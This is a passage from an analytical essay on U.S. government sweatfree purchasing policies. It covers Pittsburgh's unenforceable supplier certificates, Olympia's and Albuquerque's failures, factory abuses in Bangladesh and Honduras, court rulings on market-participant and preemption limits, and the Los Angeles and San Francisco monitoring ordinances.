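The counts therefore measure votes, not how much clothing the policies cover. Los Angeles and the Edinburg Common School District, in rural New York, each count as one despite their great difference in size. The Forum puts all American governments' spending on clothing at about $10 billion a year, but it has no figure for the share covered by a sweatfree policy. Carnegie Council noted that the federal government, which was spending about $4 billion a year on textiles and clothing, had no such policy.

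The list is also a poor guide to which policies are in effect. It omits New York City, presumably because a court struck down the city's 2001 ordinance. It still includes North Olmsted, although that city's finance director had told Claeson in 2005 that the city was not implementing the ban.

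## Pittsburgh, Albuquerque and Olympia: rules that nobody could check

Pittsburgh applied its sweatshop rule for longer than North Olmsted did. The council passed Ordinance 32 in 1997, and ten years later the city's contractors were still signing the accompanying form. That makes Pittsburgh a fairer test of supplier certification than North Olmsted, which neglected its ban.

Pittsburgh awards most contracts to the "lowest responsible bidder", and the ordinance excluded from that term any bidder who had obtained goods for the city from a sweatshop. A factory counted as a sweatshop unless it met seven conditions, one of which was that it employed nobody under 15. A single 14-year-old worker was therefore enough to disqualify a bidder, even if the bidder did not know about the child.

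The form required much less than the ordinance, which was concerned with actual conditions in the factory. Contractors certified only that "nothing has come to [their] attention" to suggest sweatshop conditions, so a contractor who had heard of no problems could sign truthfully even if the factory was a sweatshop.

### Why the certificate rewarded not looking

Suppose two dealers are considering bidding for the city's police shirts. The contract would bring a profit of $2,000, and investigating the factory would cost $500. The first dealer doesn't investigate, signs the form truthfully and keeps the $2,000. The second investigates and, if the factory is decent, signs the same form and keeps $1,500. If it is a sweatshop, the second dealer has to find another factory, lie, or withdraw and lose the $500. If half of all factories are sweatshops and the dealer withdraws on finding one, investigating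 yields an average profit of $500, a quarter of what the dealer would make by not asking.

The city gave dealers no credit for checking, so a dealer could only lose money by asking. Some might still have asked out of conscience, but the city could not have told which ones did.

Pittsburgh City Council declared in *Pittsburgh, PA Authorizing a Full Audit of Compliance with Anti-Sweatshop Ordinance* (2007) that sweatshop conditions in the clothing industry "could be considered the norm and not the exception". If that was right, a shirt from a dealer who had never asked how it was made probably came from a sweatshop, and the dealer's signature did not make that any less likely.

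The wording also made false statements hard to punish. To cancel a contract for dishonesty, the city would have had to prove what the dealer knew, which is harder than proving what happened in a factory.

Campaigners can try to inform vendors by passing on what workers tell them. The Pittsburgh Anti-Sweatshop Community Alliance tried something similar with Allegheny County, which had copied the city's standard. *Onorato Drops the Ball on PA Human Rights Initiative*, by the group's co-founder (Miller, 2009), says the group gave the county testimony from workers who sewed for its suppliers, including Gildan, Hanes and Rocky Brands. The companies rejected the testimony. The Allegheny County Council ordinance covers only facts that lead a vendor to believe there is a violation, so a company that does not believe its workers can keep signing the required statement. The rule is weaker still because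 the signed statement alone satisfies it, and it applies only to purchases over $30,000.

### The audit of 2007

The audit grew out of a plan, approved by Pittsburgh's council in February 2007, to buy goods jointly with Allegheny County. Mayor Luke Ravenstahl said bulk discounts could save the city $1 million a year. Anti-sweatshop activists raised concerns, and Council President Doug Shields sponsored a resolution that gave the city controller 90 days to begin auditing compliance with Ordinance 32. Shields wanted to know whether the city was using the forms "as the law requires", according to a Pittsburgh Post-Gazette story that the IWW reprinted, but he said the city had no way to verify definitively that its suppliers avoided foreign sweatshops.

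The council had ordered a performance audit. The Pittsburgh City Controller's Office's *Performance Audits* explains that such audits test whether a program meets its goals as well as whether it complies with the law. The acting controller, Tony Pokora, could therefore examine whether the forms worked, not just whether the city had them on file. He also looked at how other governments handled the problem, including San Francisco, which required factory disclosure and employed an enforcement officer. Published accounts of the audit don't give the number of contracts or certificates his staff examined, and they mention no factory visits. The audit is best read as a judgment on the rule's design, and it did not measure how many sweatshop goods the city had bought.

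Pokora presented the report to the mayor and council on July 10, 2007. He found that the certification "does not ensure that the products purchased by the City are sweatfree", and that the most effective remedy was independent monitoring of the places where the goods were made. He told the press that the ordinance "has no teeth to it whatsoever", according to a Post-Gazette story that appears in IWW's *Pittsburgh Sweatshop Audit Strengthens Sweatshop Alliance's Demands on Pirates Baseball Club* (2007).

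SweatFree Communities' *Newsletter #16* (2007) announced that Pittsburgh was "not in compliance" with its own ordinance, while the city's finance director, Scott Kunka, wrote that the city was enforcing it. They probably meant different things. The same newsletter reports that all of the city's service and commodity contractors signed the certificate, so Kunka's staff seem to have been doing the paperwork. But the ordinance excluded bidders who had actually obtained sweatshop goods, and signed certificates would not have identified them.

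Pokora made five recommendations, though the press and the campaigners reported only those on disclosure and monitoring. He wanted the city and the county to require vendors to name the factory that made the goods and to state what its workers earned. A "monitoring organization", which he did not specify, could then check wages, hours, and health and safety. The Pittsburgh campaigners wrote in the IWW's *Allegheny county sweatshops* that they expected many companies to lie, but they thought disclosure would still give workers and outsiders something specific to check.

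Kunka promised to ask the city's Law Department to study the changes, but the city does not seem to have made them. The International Labor Rights Forum's later list of sweatfree policies still shows no factory disclosure for Pittsburgh.

The county had adopted its version of the certificate in March 2007, four months before Pokora reported that Pittsburgh's did not work. Its ordinance also required the county controller to finish an audit by March 2009, but the audit only had to cover how the purchasing division handled the statements, chose bidders and kept records. The county could have passed with a complete file of certificates from vendors who knew nothing about how their goods were made. In July 2009, Miller complained that the county executive's administration had failed to put an effective policy in place. That is a campaigner's judgment, and it is hard to see how the administration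 could have made the policy effective when the law required only a signature.

### Albuquerque: a recommendation that staff forgot

Albuquerque's memorial of 2000 had standards much like Pittsburgh's but no legal force. In 2005 Laura Mason, the director of the city council's office, said the city was not carrying it out. Mason had been there when the council passed it but did not remember it. She suggested that the council might have wanted to appease a group of activists. After someone asked about the memorial, the city took it off its website.

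The purchasing staff were able to apply social preferences. They gave local vendors a 5 percent advantage over outsiders and had another preference for recycled material. To apply the local preference, a buyer needed only the certification form that the vendor sent with its bid and a simple calculation. The memorial told the city to ask suppliers in writing about working conditions, but it did not require buyers to act or tell them what to do with the replies.

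### Olympia: answers that nobody could grade

Olympia, Washington, used its questionnaire about factories to request more information than Pittsburgh did. The campaigners behind the resolution told the city they did not want a mere gesture, and the city made a real attempt to carry out the resolution. Starting in July 2004, an intern built a database of acceptable clothing sources that city employees could consult before buying.

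By March 2005 the intern had left and the program was in trouble. Debbie Krumpolson, a city staff member, reported that vendors struggled to get answers to the questionnaire. When answers did arrive, the staff were unsure which ones counted as "clean".

The resolution drew its standards from international agreements such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which proclaims a right to "just and favourable remuneration" but gives no hourly rate. A factory might report that it pays the legal minimum wage, has no union, works 55 hours a week in busy months and passes yearly inspections by a firm that the brand hires. Two clerks could reach opposite decisions about whether to accept that factory, and both could defend them. To grade the answers consistently, the city would have needed a minimum wage for each country, a limit on hours and a list of inspectors it trusted.

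Even a clear standard would have been hard to apply, because Olympia had no central purchasing agent. Departments placed their own bulk orders, and some employees bought clothing themselves and claimed the money back. Several staff had changed jobs since July, and some current staff did not know the database existed. Employees kept making questionable purchases, and vendors saw little reason to change their stock.

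The report to the council proposed modest changes. The city could write to all its vendors about the policy, centralize its purchasing, and pay an intern for one school quarter a year to update the database. The campaign's Dick Meyer offered to host an unpaid intern if there was no money for a paid one. A rule that depends on an unpaid intern is fragile, but Olympia learned within a year what was going wrong, while Pittsburgh took ten years.

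### What investigators found in the factories

None of these three cities could say what conditions were like in the factories that made its uniforms. For the SweatFree Communities report *Subsidizing Sweatshops*, Lawson and Claeson (2008) investigated 12 factories in nine countries that sewed for eight uniform brands. They found the factories mainly through the public records of Maine, Los Angeles, Milwaukee and San Francisco, which all required factory disclosure. Pittsburgh's certificates did not give factory addresses.

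Local labor and human rights groups did most of the interviews, in workers' homes or other safe places away from the factory. They adapted a common questionnaire on pay, hours, safety, child labor, discipline and unions. For some factories, Lawson and Claeson also used investigations by the Worker Rights Consortium, an independent monitor that works for universities and cities, and in one case relied on press reports.

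In Chittagong, Bangladesh, researchers spoke to 24 workers at Arena Fashion Wear, which made underwear for Bob Barker, an American company that supplies prisons and jails. Five of them earned less than the legal minimum of about $24 a month. Nine were between 14 and 18, and the law limited workers of that age to five hours a day, but all nine worked far longer. Most of the 24 said they had to work 80 to 100 hours of overtime a month. Before buyers' inspectors arrived, managers told workers to exaggerate their wages and handed out duplicate attendance cards that showed legal hours, which the managers collected afterwards.

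The Alamode factory in Honduras sewed public uniforms for Lion Apparel, Cintas and Fechheimer Brothers. Its punch cards showed the working day ending at 4:30 p.m., but workers said they usually stayed until at least 6, sometimes until 9, and were not paid for the extra hours. They also said the factory tested women for pregnancy every March and fired those who were pregnant. The Worker Rights Consortium interviewed 14 workers as a group and reported that their fear of talking was among the greatest it had found at any factory in the region.

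Lion replied that its employees visited the factory regularly and that neither they nor outside auditors had found any violations, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *usa ngo report alleges companies supplying state uniforms source products from firms*. Lion may well have been telling the truth about its visits, but an inspector who compared Alamode's payroll with its punch cards would have seen nothing wrong if the cards were false, as the workers said they were. Lion could have certified in good faith on Pittsburgh's form that no violations had come to its attention.

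Lawson and Claeson were not neutral. They urged public bodies to join a consortium that SweatFree Communities was promoting, in which governments would share the cost of inspections. An earlier campaign leaflet by SweatFree Communities and Global Exchange, another activist group, had called for factory disclosure and independent investigation, which the 2008 report also supports. The garment workers' union UNITE HERE, whose members compete with imports, donated the printing. *Lapses by Governments May Support Sweatshops* (Casabona, 2008) described SweatFree Communities as affiliated with the union. The interviewers knew that the purpose was to promote sweatfree purchasing, and they did not choose workers at random.

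The report therefore cannot show what share of public uniforms came from sweatshops. Its sample may have left out the worst factories, since it came from those that suppliers were willing to name. But the report is good evidence that some suppliers to American governments were using factories with serious abuses. Its accounts are specific, and sources outside the campaign support some of them. For example, the Dominican labor department ordered a factory owned by the uniform maker Propper to rehire 30 union leaders it had fired.

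Factory disclosure had limits too. Shipping records from February 2006 linked Bob Barker's supply chain to KTS Textile, a sister factory of Arena. A fire at KTS killed many workers that month. Bob Barker denied that KTS had made anything for it, and refused to name its subcontractors when San Francisco asked about the link.

### What Pittsburgh got from an unenforced rule

A defender of these policies could reply that even an unenforced rule leaves a record, gives critics a legal basis for action and builds support for a better policy. Pittsburgh's experience supports part of this argument. The council's resolution cited Ordinance 32 and the controller's duty to audit compliance with city ordinances. Without the ordinance, Pokora would have had no sweatshop rule to audit. Albuquerque's memorial created no duty to audit, and the city could ignore it without a vote.

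Pittsburgh's records were much less useful than those of governments that required addresses. Ten years of certificates showed Pokora who had signed, but not where anything came from. Lawson and Claeson's researchers used the other governments' records to find workers in Chittagong. Their research also gave officials a reason to write to particular suppliers. Shortly before the report came out, Wisconsin's secretary of administration, Michael Morgan, wrote to the company Bob Barker that the state expected it to get any violations corrected. Morgan threatened no penalty and described no particular violation. He said only that the report covered factories that might supply the company. But Pittsburgh's files gave its officials no reason to single out any supplier.

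Pittsburgh did have a constituency. Celeste Taylor, a member of the Alliance who also sat on the board of SweatFree Communities, said that the audit gave campaigners "a lot of credibility and direction". A week before Pokora presented the audit, the Alliance wrote to the controller asking for a "Report Card" on PNC Park, the Pirates' baseball stadium. In 2010 the council held a hearing at which a Bangladeshi labor organizer testified about a factory that made baseball merchandise, according to IWW's *Ethan Orlinski of MLB receives testimony from Pittsburgh City Council about sweatshop*. But the ordinance may not have created this constituency. The campaigners cared at least as much about the Pirates, whose merchandise the city did not buy, and might have organized without any city rule.

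The ordinance also gave officials an answer to critics. When Pokora said that the rule had no teeth, Kunka could reply that the city was enforcing it, which was true as far as the forms went. The council has amended the relevant section of the city code several times since the audit, most recently in 2020, to cover matters such as tied bids and bid protests. The section still contains the seven standards from 1997 and still does not require a bidder to name a factory.

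## Massachusetts and New York City: what courts let a government buyer demand

Suppliers had little reason to fight Pittsburgh's certificate in court, because they could sign it without changing anything. New York City passed a much more demanding law in 2001, and a judge struck it down three years later at the mayor's request. In challenges to such rules, courts mostly ask whether the government is acting as a buyer or a regulator, and whether a higher level of government has already dealt with the subject.

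### When a buyer becomes a regulator

The Constitution's Commerce Clause lets Congress regulate trade among the states and with foreign countries. Courts also read it as barring states from obstructing that trade when Congress has passed no law about it. Under the market participant doctrine, however, a state or city acting as an ordinary buyer is free from some limits that bind it as a regulator. Ohio could not forbid its shops to sell shirts sewn in Kentucky, for example, but it could refuse to buy those shirts for its own troopers. Other buyers may choose where they shop, and the Supreme Court has found no sign that the Constitution denies states the same freedom.

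Preemption, the displacement of a state or local rule by a higher level of government, is a separate limit. It applies when a state's rule interferes with a law Congress has passed. As Wisconsin learned, being a buyer gives a state much less protection against preemption.

Wisconsin kept a list of companies that had broken the National Labor Relations Act, the federal law on unions and collective bargaining, in three separate cases within five years. State agencies could not buy from a listed company for three years. In 1982 the state listed Gould Inc., based in Illinois, after courts had enforced four orders against its divisions. None of the divisions was in Wisconsin, and Gould no longer owned any of them. The state also refused to buy other companies' products that contained Gould parts.

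In *Wisconsin Department of Industry, Labor and Human Relations v. Gould Inc.* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously struck down Wisconsin's ban on buying from companies that had repeatedly violated the National Labor Relations Act. Wisconsin admitted that it wanted to deter violations, and the justices saw no other believable purpose in a rule that excluded companies automatically. Congress had given the National Labor Relations Board the job of enforcing the act, mainly by correcting violations, and Wisconsin had added its own punishment. At least four other states had similar laws, and each one further weakened the Board's control. The Court therefore found the ban "tantamount to regulation", even though Wisconsin carried it out through its purchasing. A private company may boycott firms that break labor law, but the justices held that a state has more power than a private buyer and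 must accept tighter limits.

Seven years later, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a labor condition in *Building & Construction Trades Council of the Metropolitan District v. Associated Builders* (1993), usually called *Boston Harbor*. The Massachusetts Water Resources Authority was cleaning up Boston Harbor under a court order, and it paid for and owned the new sewage plants. Its project manager negotiated an agreement with the construction unions to keep labor relations stable until the work was finished, and the authority required every winning bidder to accept it. Nonunion employers sued. The justices unanimously held that federal labor law did not preempt the requirement, because the authority was acting as the owner of a project and a private owner could have done the same. It helped that Congress had expressly allowed agreements of this type in the construction industry.

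Wisconsin's ban was a company-wide condition because it punished Gould for conduct unrelated to the state's purchases. The water authority's condition, by contrast, covered only the work it was paying for.

Lower courts have had trouble with the cases in between. Many concern labor-peace agreements, in which an employer and a union promise to avoid strikes and other disruption. Riojas (2025) found that the federal appeals courts all accept a market participant exception to labor preemption but disagree about the test for it. According to OnLabor's *a narrow preemption exception*, one city that required a labor-peace agreement at its airport won because the requirement was narrow and the city wanted an efficient airport that could compete with private businesses. Hartley's *Preemption's Market Participant Immunity* explains that living-wage conditions often need the same exception because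 ordinary labor preemption would invalidate many of them.

Campaigners still rely on the difference between a city's own projects and a contractor's other business. Protect Borrowers' *NYC Compendium Holding Corporations Accountable Using City Contracts* (2026) proposes that New York City stop its contractors from forcing workers to take disputes to private arbitrators instead of courts. The advocacy group concedes that federal arbitration law may prevent the city from imposing this ban across a contractor's whole business, but argues that the city can impose it on projects it pays for. That is probably the right place to draw the line. However, the group relies on a doctrine from Commerce Clause cases, and the city would do better to argue from *Boston Harbor*, because the Supreme Court warned in *Gould* that the doctrine doesn't automatically carry over to subjects on which Congress has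 legislated.

### The Massachusetts Burma law

In the 1980s, 25 states and 164 local governments either boycotted companies that did business in South Africa or sold their stock in those companies. Byron Rushing, a Massachusetts state representative, had worked for such laws. In 1996 he sponsored one about Burma, where a military government was violating human rights on a large scale.

The Massachusetts law required officials to keep a list of companies that did business in Burma, and barred state agencies from buying from them. Even a single franchise or distribution agreement counted as doing business. Agencies could still buy medical supplies from a listed company, and could accept its bid if every comparable offer was more than 10 percent higher.

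Unlike North Olmsted, Massachusetts was a big enough customer for large companies to notice. Eastman Kodak, Hewlett-Packard and Apple cut ties with Burma soon after the law passed, according to Governing's *Sanctions Showdown*, though the timing alone does not prove the law was the reason.

Three months after Massachusetts acted, Congress imposed its own sanctions on Burma. It cut off most aid, authorized the president to ban new American investment, and told him to develop a common strategy with other countries. In 1998 the National Foreign Trade Council, a business association with 34 members on the Massachusetts list, sued the state. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the federal sanctions preempted the state's law.

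The justices found three conflicts. Congress had let the president tighten or lift sanctions as events required, but the Massachusetts ban had no end date, so he had less to offer Burma's rulers in return for reform. Congress had also limited the economic pressure to Americans and new investment, while Massachusetts penalized foreign companies and old investments too. Finally, the state's law had interfered with efforts to pursue a joint strategy with other countries. The European Union and Japan filed complaints against the United States at the World Trade Organization, and an American official said that meetings with the Europeans often focused on what to do about Massachusetts instead of Burma. The Court ruled that the state's law could not stand even though the state and Congress wanted the same result. In a footnote, it cited *Gould* and said that a state does not escape preemption by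 acting through its spending.

At the oral argument, Justice David Souter suggested that states could condemn Burma's government in words and leave economic measures to the federal government. Thomas Barnico, the state's lawyer, doubted that this would clear Massachusetts's conscience if its money was indirectly supporting the regime (Stumberg 2000, *Preemption & Human Rights*). Ed Boyle had made a similar argument in North Olmsted about being a party to exploitation. It may be a good moral argument, but it could not save the law once Congress had chosen a different policy.

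### What *Crosby* left undecided

The federal appeals court in Boston had struck down the Burma law on three grounds, but the Supreme Court ruled on only one, the conflict with federal sanctions. It did not decide whether the law would have intruded on the federal government's power over foreign affairs if Congress had imposed no sanctions, or whether the law violated the Commerce Clause's limits on state interference with foreign trade. The Court therefore did not decide whether the market participant doctrine protects a state that turns down a supplier because of its business abroad. It also left open the narrower questions of whether Congress had taken over the whole subject of sanctions on Burma and whether judges in such cases should begin by presuming that the state law survives.

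The appeals court's broader rulings still mattered. Stumberg, who had co-written a brief in the case for 78 members of Congress, noted that the Supreme Court had neither endorsed nor weakened them. Federal trial judges had already cited them against Miami-Dade County's boycott of Cuba and a California insurance law. Maine, which passed its sweatshop law the following year, is in the appeals court's jurisdiction.

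Some legal authorities had sided with states and cities. The U.S. Department of Justice (1986) had concluded that state and local divestment laws aimed at South Africa fell within the market participant doctrine. Maryland's highest court upheld Baltimore's South Africa law in 1989, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen. In *U.S. Supreme Court Knocks Down State Burma Law*, Spiro (2000) doubted that *Crosby* would be the last word.

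Since then, laws that single out a country have done badly in court unless Congress has approved them. A federal court struck down Illinois's sanctions on Sudan in February 2007 (Congressional Research Service 2007). But in 2010 Congress authorized states and cities to divest from companies with large investments in Iran's energy industry and shielded those measures from preemption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *State and Local Economic Sanctions*.

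### New York City's uniform law

Nine months after *Crosby*, New York's city council voted 39 to 5 for a law on uniforms and other textiles. The city spent up to $70 million a year on these goods. Mayor Rudolph Giuliani vetoed the law on March 30, 2001, and called it "socialist economics". The council overrode the veto 44 to 4 on April 25.

The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 20* (2001) applied to contracts above $2,500. It also covered uniforms that employees, such as police officers, bought with city vouchers. Bidders had to give the names and addresses of every subcontractor and factory, along with the wages and health benefits for each type of job, and the public could inspect the answers. Bidders also had to admit independent monitors if the city asked. If the monitors found a violation, the contractor would pay for the inspection. A false claim under the law would cost at least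 $5,000.

The law also had a formula for wages, which North Olmsted's ban seems to have lacked. American workers had to receive at least $8.75 an hour, of which $7.50 had to be cash wages and the rest could be health benefits. Full-time work at $7.50 an hour paid $15,600 a year, slightly above the federal poverty guideline for a family of three at the time. For other countries, the city comptroller would adjust the minimum to the local standard of living. The index suggested in the law multiplied a country's real income per person by the share of its economy that went to non-military consumption, then compared the result with the American one. A country that scored a fifth as high as the United States would have a minimum of about $1.75 an hour.

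### Barenberg's argument and the *Gould* problem

Mark Barenberg, a Columbia law professor who chaired the board of the Worker Rights Consortium, argued in The Nation that New York City's law would survive a court challenge, although Massachusetts's Burma law had not. Massachusetts had singled out one country to change its government's policy. New York's terms applied to anyone who sold clothes to the city, wherever the factory was, and covered matters such as wages and safety that already appeared in purchasing rules. Barenberg was not a neutral observer, and he later helped represent the council in court.

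Barenberg's argument is a good answer to *Crosby*. The uniform law did not limit how the president could deal with any particular government, and a factory in Honduras with decent conditions could sell to New York whatever the Honduran government did. But Wisconsin's law had not singled out a country either, so he needed another answer to *Gould*.

The best argument for New York's law is that it concerned the goods the city was buying. Contractors had to pay the higher wage "in the performance of a contract" with the city, and the law did not set wages for their other orders. That resembles the water authority's condition in Boston. But the council's definition of a responsible manufacturer was broader. It required compliance with all applicable labor laws and banned dealings with any subcontractor in violation, and neither duty was limited to city orders. If the city had dropped an American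 company for breaking federal labor law at a factory that made nothing for the city, it would have acted much as Wisconsin did. The drafters apparently saw this risk, because they made an exception for cases where federal law prevents the city from attaching the condition.

The bans in North Olmsted and Pittsburgh are more vulnerable to a challenge under *Gould* because they require factories to let workers form unions. The National Labor Relations Act already protects that right in most American factories, so a city that canceled a contract over a violation would add a second penalty. The act generally doesn't apply to factories abroad, so *Gould* would be much less of an obstacle there.

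Barenberg also said that a city acting as a consumer "can discriminate in the ways any consumer does", which is roughly true under the Commerce Clause but too broad where Congress has legislated. The Nation warned that the Supreme Court might tolerate New York's ordinance alone but not hundreds of copies, and treated such a ruling as potentially "radical". But the justices had used similar reasoning in *Gould* when they counted the other states with laws like Wisconsin's.

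A buyer's stated purpose also matters. New York's council wrote that it wanted quality at the lowest responsible price, as any buyer does, but it also wanted the city's spending to improve "economic and social wellbeing", which sounds more like public policy. (San Francisco's *Sweatfree Contracting Ordinance* calls the city "a major market participant".) New York could probably have defended its wage and disclosure terms for the uniforms it was buying, but the broader duties were at risk.

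### Why New York lost

Michael Bloomberg, who succeeded Giuliani as mayor, continued to oppose the law, and on November 30, 2004, Justice Michael Stallman declared it void in *Mayor of City of N.Y. v Council of City of N.Y* (2004). Stallman sat on the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court despite its name.

Stallman's first ground was the division of power within city government. The city charter gives the mayor nearly exclusive authority over contracts. The council had let the comptroller, a separately elected official who audits the city's finances, set the required wage in every country where the city's clothing was made and decide whether a supplier had violated the law. If the comptroller found a violation, the contracting agency had to act. Stallman held that this curtailed the mayor's power by letting the comptroller set contract terms and exclude suppliers. Under state law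 and the charter, the council could curtail an elected official's power only with voters' approval in a referendum, and it had not held one. He also objected that the council had replaced the charter's idea of a responsible bidder with its own.

The second ground was that state law preempted the city's. In 2002 the New York State legislature passed its own rule on clothing purchases and mentioned the city's law with apparent approval. The state rule required bidders to attest that their factories obeyed labor laws and to name subcontractors and plants "if known". Local governments could adopt the same terms. Stallman read this as a choice between the state's terms and none. The council replied, fairly, that legislators were unlikely to praise a law they meant to abolish. But Stallman reasoned that they had no need to offer cities the state's terms if cities were free to write any terms they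 liked.

The state's terms were much weaker than the city's. As in Pittsburgh, a dealer could comply truthfully without asking where the shirts came from.

The council might have fixed the first defect by holding a referendum or by redrafting the law to leave the decisions with the mayor's agencies, but fixing the second would have required the state legislature to act. The council does not appear to have appealed.

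Stallman did not rule on the mayor's claims that the law was vague, broke the state's competitive bidding rules, conflicted with federal statutes and intruded on foreign policy. His summary of the mayor's case does not mention the Commerce Clause. The New York ruling is therefore not evidence that the Constitution stops a city from rejecting sweatshop goods.

The bidding claim could have defeated the law anyway. The council had also passed a law on benefits for the domestic partners of city contractors' employees, and another trial judge ordered Bloomberg to enforce it. The New York Appellate Division reversed that order in *Matter of Council of City of N.Y. v Bloomberg* (2005). According to The New York Sun's *High Court Rules Domestic Partners Benefit Law Invalid*, the appeals judges found a conflict with the state's bidding law, and New York's highest court then ruled 4 to 3 that state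 and federal law took precedence.

### Cleveland and the power of the state

A state can also override a city's contract condition years after the city adopts it. From 2003, Cleveland required contractors on city construction contracts worth $100,000 or more to have city residents work at least 20 percent of the hours, and penalized contractors who fell short. In 2016, Ohio's legislature banned such requirements. Cleveland sued, citing the home-rule clause of the state constitution, which gives cities powers of local self-government.

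The Campaign to Defend Local Solutions, a group that opposes state preemption of local laws, filed a brief supporting Cleveland in 2017. It argued that a city's control over its own contracts is central to self-government, and noted that cities regularly use contracts to favor veterans, minority-owned businesses or sustainable goods. Two lower courts sided with Cleveland, but the Supreme Court of Ohio ruled 4 to 3 for the state in *Cleveland v. State* (2019).

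The majority could not agree on a reason. Three justices relied on a clause that lets the legislature provide for the welfare of employees, and they thought that welfare included the freedom to live in one city and work in another. The other four justices rejected that reading. One of them, Pat DeWine, still voted for the state. He thought Cleveland was regulating contractors, even though it acted by contract, because it used penalties to control their behavior. Under home rule, a general state law overrides local regulation.

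DeWine's reasoning could apply to North Olmsted's ban, which also used the threat of losing a contract to influence how other people ran their businesses. If Ohio's legislature forbade cities to ask about factory conditions, North Olmsted would have a hard time defending the ban, even if the ban satisfied every federal test.

### What helps a condition survive

The cases do not add up to a single test, but a purchasing condition is more likely to survive if:

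- It covers only the goods or work the government is paying for. A company-wide condition, such as a rule that an AI developer must safety-test every model it trains, is easier to attack as regulation.
- It serves an interest that a private buyer might have, such as avoiding strikes on a building site. A rule meant to punish past lawbreaking is at greater risk, especially if it excludes companies automatically.
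- Congress has not set up its own system for the same conduct, or has expressly allowed local action.
- It applies to suppliers from every country and does not try to change a foreign government's policy.
- State law leaves the city free to set the condition, and the condition fits the state's bidding rules. The city should check this first, because New York and Cleveland both lost under state law.
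- The officials who enforce it already have power over contracts. An independent enforcer may be more willing to act against a supplier, but New York's council could not give that job to the comptroller without a referendum.

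## Los Angeles and San Francisco: paying for independent inspection

Three weeks before a judge struck down New York City's uniform law, the Los Angeles City Council voted 13 to 0 for a similar one. It also agreed to spend $50,000 on a monitor to inspect factories, which neither North Olmsted nor Pittsburgh had done. San Francisco followed in September 2005 with $100,000 for enforcement. Both cities eventually used the same monitor, and its reports are the best evidence of what a city gets by paying for independent inspection.

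### What Los Angeles asked of suppliers

Los Angeles' *Ordinance No. 176291* (2004) applies to goods contracts worth more than $25,000 and lasting more than three months. Before winning one, a supplier must sign a code of conduct under oath. The supplier promises to obey the labor, safety and environmental laws that apply to it, as well as the labor obligations of the country where the goods are made. It also promises "good faith measures" to ensure that its subcontractors follow the code.

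Contractors make the promise about subcontractors only to "the best of the contractor's knowledge", which resembles the wording that let Pittsburgh's dealers avoid asking questions. But suppliers of clothing and footwear must also ensure that workers receive a "procurement living wage", and that promise isn't limited to what the supplier knows. A uniform dealer who never asked what the sewing workers earned could therefore still break the code.

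The ordinance does not mention factory addresses. The union UNITE HERE's *L.A. Passes "No-Sweat" Ordinance 13-0* (2004) lists public disclosure of subcontractors among the law's features. Los Angeles later collected the addresses, and the duty to provide them probably came from the written instructions that the ordinance required the Department of General Services to issue.

That department runs the program and must review any allegation promptly. It can consider press reports and information from local groups as well as the supplier's own account. If it confirms a violation, it can recommend that the city demand access for independent monitors, require training at the factory, withhold payment until the factory complies, or end the contract. It can also recommend a penalty of $1,000 or 20 percent of the value of the goods, whichever is greater. On a $100,000 order of boots, the penalty would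 be $20,000, which could easily exceed the dealer's profit. The ordinance doesn't require the city to try milder measures before ending a contract, though supporters described termination as a last resort for suppliers that corrected nothing.

Los Angeles also closed a gap in North Olmsted's policy, which hadn't covered uniforms that officers bought themselves. McGreevy (2004), in *Council Adopts Anti-Sweatshop Law*, reported that firms on city-approved lists for employee purchases would have to sign the code too.

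### The living wage and its price

To set the wage for American factories, the city takes the federal poverty guideline for a family of three, divides it by 2,080 hours (a year of full-time work) and adds 20 percent, which the employer can pay as wages or health benefits. In 2004 the guideline was $15,670, so the base wage was $7.53 an hour and the total $9.04. For factories abroad, the city scales the figure down using a World Bank index of income per person, much as New York had planned.

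William Fujioka, the city administrative officer, estimated that the living wage would add $20,000 to $70,000 a year, or 0.7 to 2.3 percent, to the $3 million that Los Angeles spent on clothing and accessories. The estimate did not include the $50,000 for a monitor to check what workers earned, which could exceed the cost of the living wage itself and would bring the total increase to between 2.3 and 4 percent.

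The wage estimate is low, but it is plausible because sewing wages make up little of a uniform's price. Suppose a $40 shirt takes an hour to sew in a Vietnamese factory that pays 92 cents an hour, and the city's standard is $1.10. Meeting the standard would add 18 cents, or less than half a percent of the shirt's price. Even if every company between the factory and the city added a markup, the increase would probably stay below 1 percent.

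Fujioka's figure was a forecast, however, and neither city seems to have published what its rule actually cost.

The local garment industry had other objections. Joe Rodriguez, who directed an association of garment contractors in Southern California, told McGreevy that the ordinance was "just for show and to pad the city payroll". Industry representatives argued that it would burden local firms that wanted to sell to the city, while the city could do little to enforce it against factories overseas.

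### Who should inspect

In their press release, the supporters expected the city to hire "an international compliance firm". Many such firms are commercial auditors that inspect factories for clothing brands and keep their findings and client lists confidential. A city that hired one might not know whether the auditor was also working for the brand whose factory it was inspecting. If it was, the auditor would have a reason to go easy on the brand, which would be a much bigger customer than Los Angeles.

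Campaigners had already argued about this in 1997, when Global Exchange and five other groups objected that the Apparel Industry Partnership's code would let accounting firms, instead of human rights groups, monitor factories. They preferred inspectors like the nonprofit Worker Rights Consortium, which publishes its reports and interviews workers away from the factory. Commercial auditors had more staff and could get into factories more easily, since the factories' customers were paying for the visit. But easy access helps little if the factory shows the auditor false records, as workers said the Alamode factory in Honduras did.

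Los Angeles chose the consortium, which was investigating the city's suppliers by 2010. San Francisco's law requires the city to hire "an independent non-profit organization" with expertise in sweatshop labor until it can monitor suppliers with its own staff. This rules out hiring a commercial auditor in the meantime.

### San Francisco's stricter version

San Francisco's supervisors passed their ordinance unanimously. Valerie Orth, who campaigned for it at Global Exchange, said the aim was to improve existing factories without forcing the city to switch contractors (Leff 2005, *SF Pledges to Use Purchasing Power to Produce Sweatshop Reform*). North Olmsted, by contrast, had gotten production of its police patches moved out of Indonesia.

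The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance amending the San Francisco Administrative Code by adding Chapter 12U* (2005) has the same $25,000 threshold as the Los Angeles law and nearly the same wage formula. The supervisors called the city a market participant. They also gave reasons that any buyer might have, for example that workers in decent conditions fall ill and change jobs less often, and make better goods.

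San Francisco imposed heavier duties than Los Angeles. A contractor was responsible for its subcontractors' compliance, and a good-faith effort was not enough. It had to list every factory before work began, and the city had to post the list online. Factories had to keep payroll and time records for three years and admit the monitor for random inspections. All overtime had to be voluntary, and no employer could make workers take pregnancy tests.

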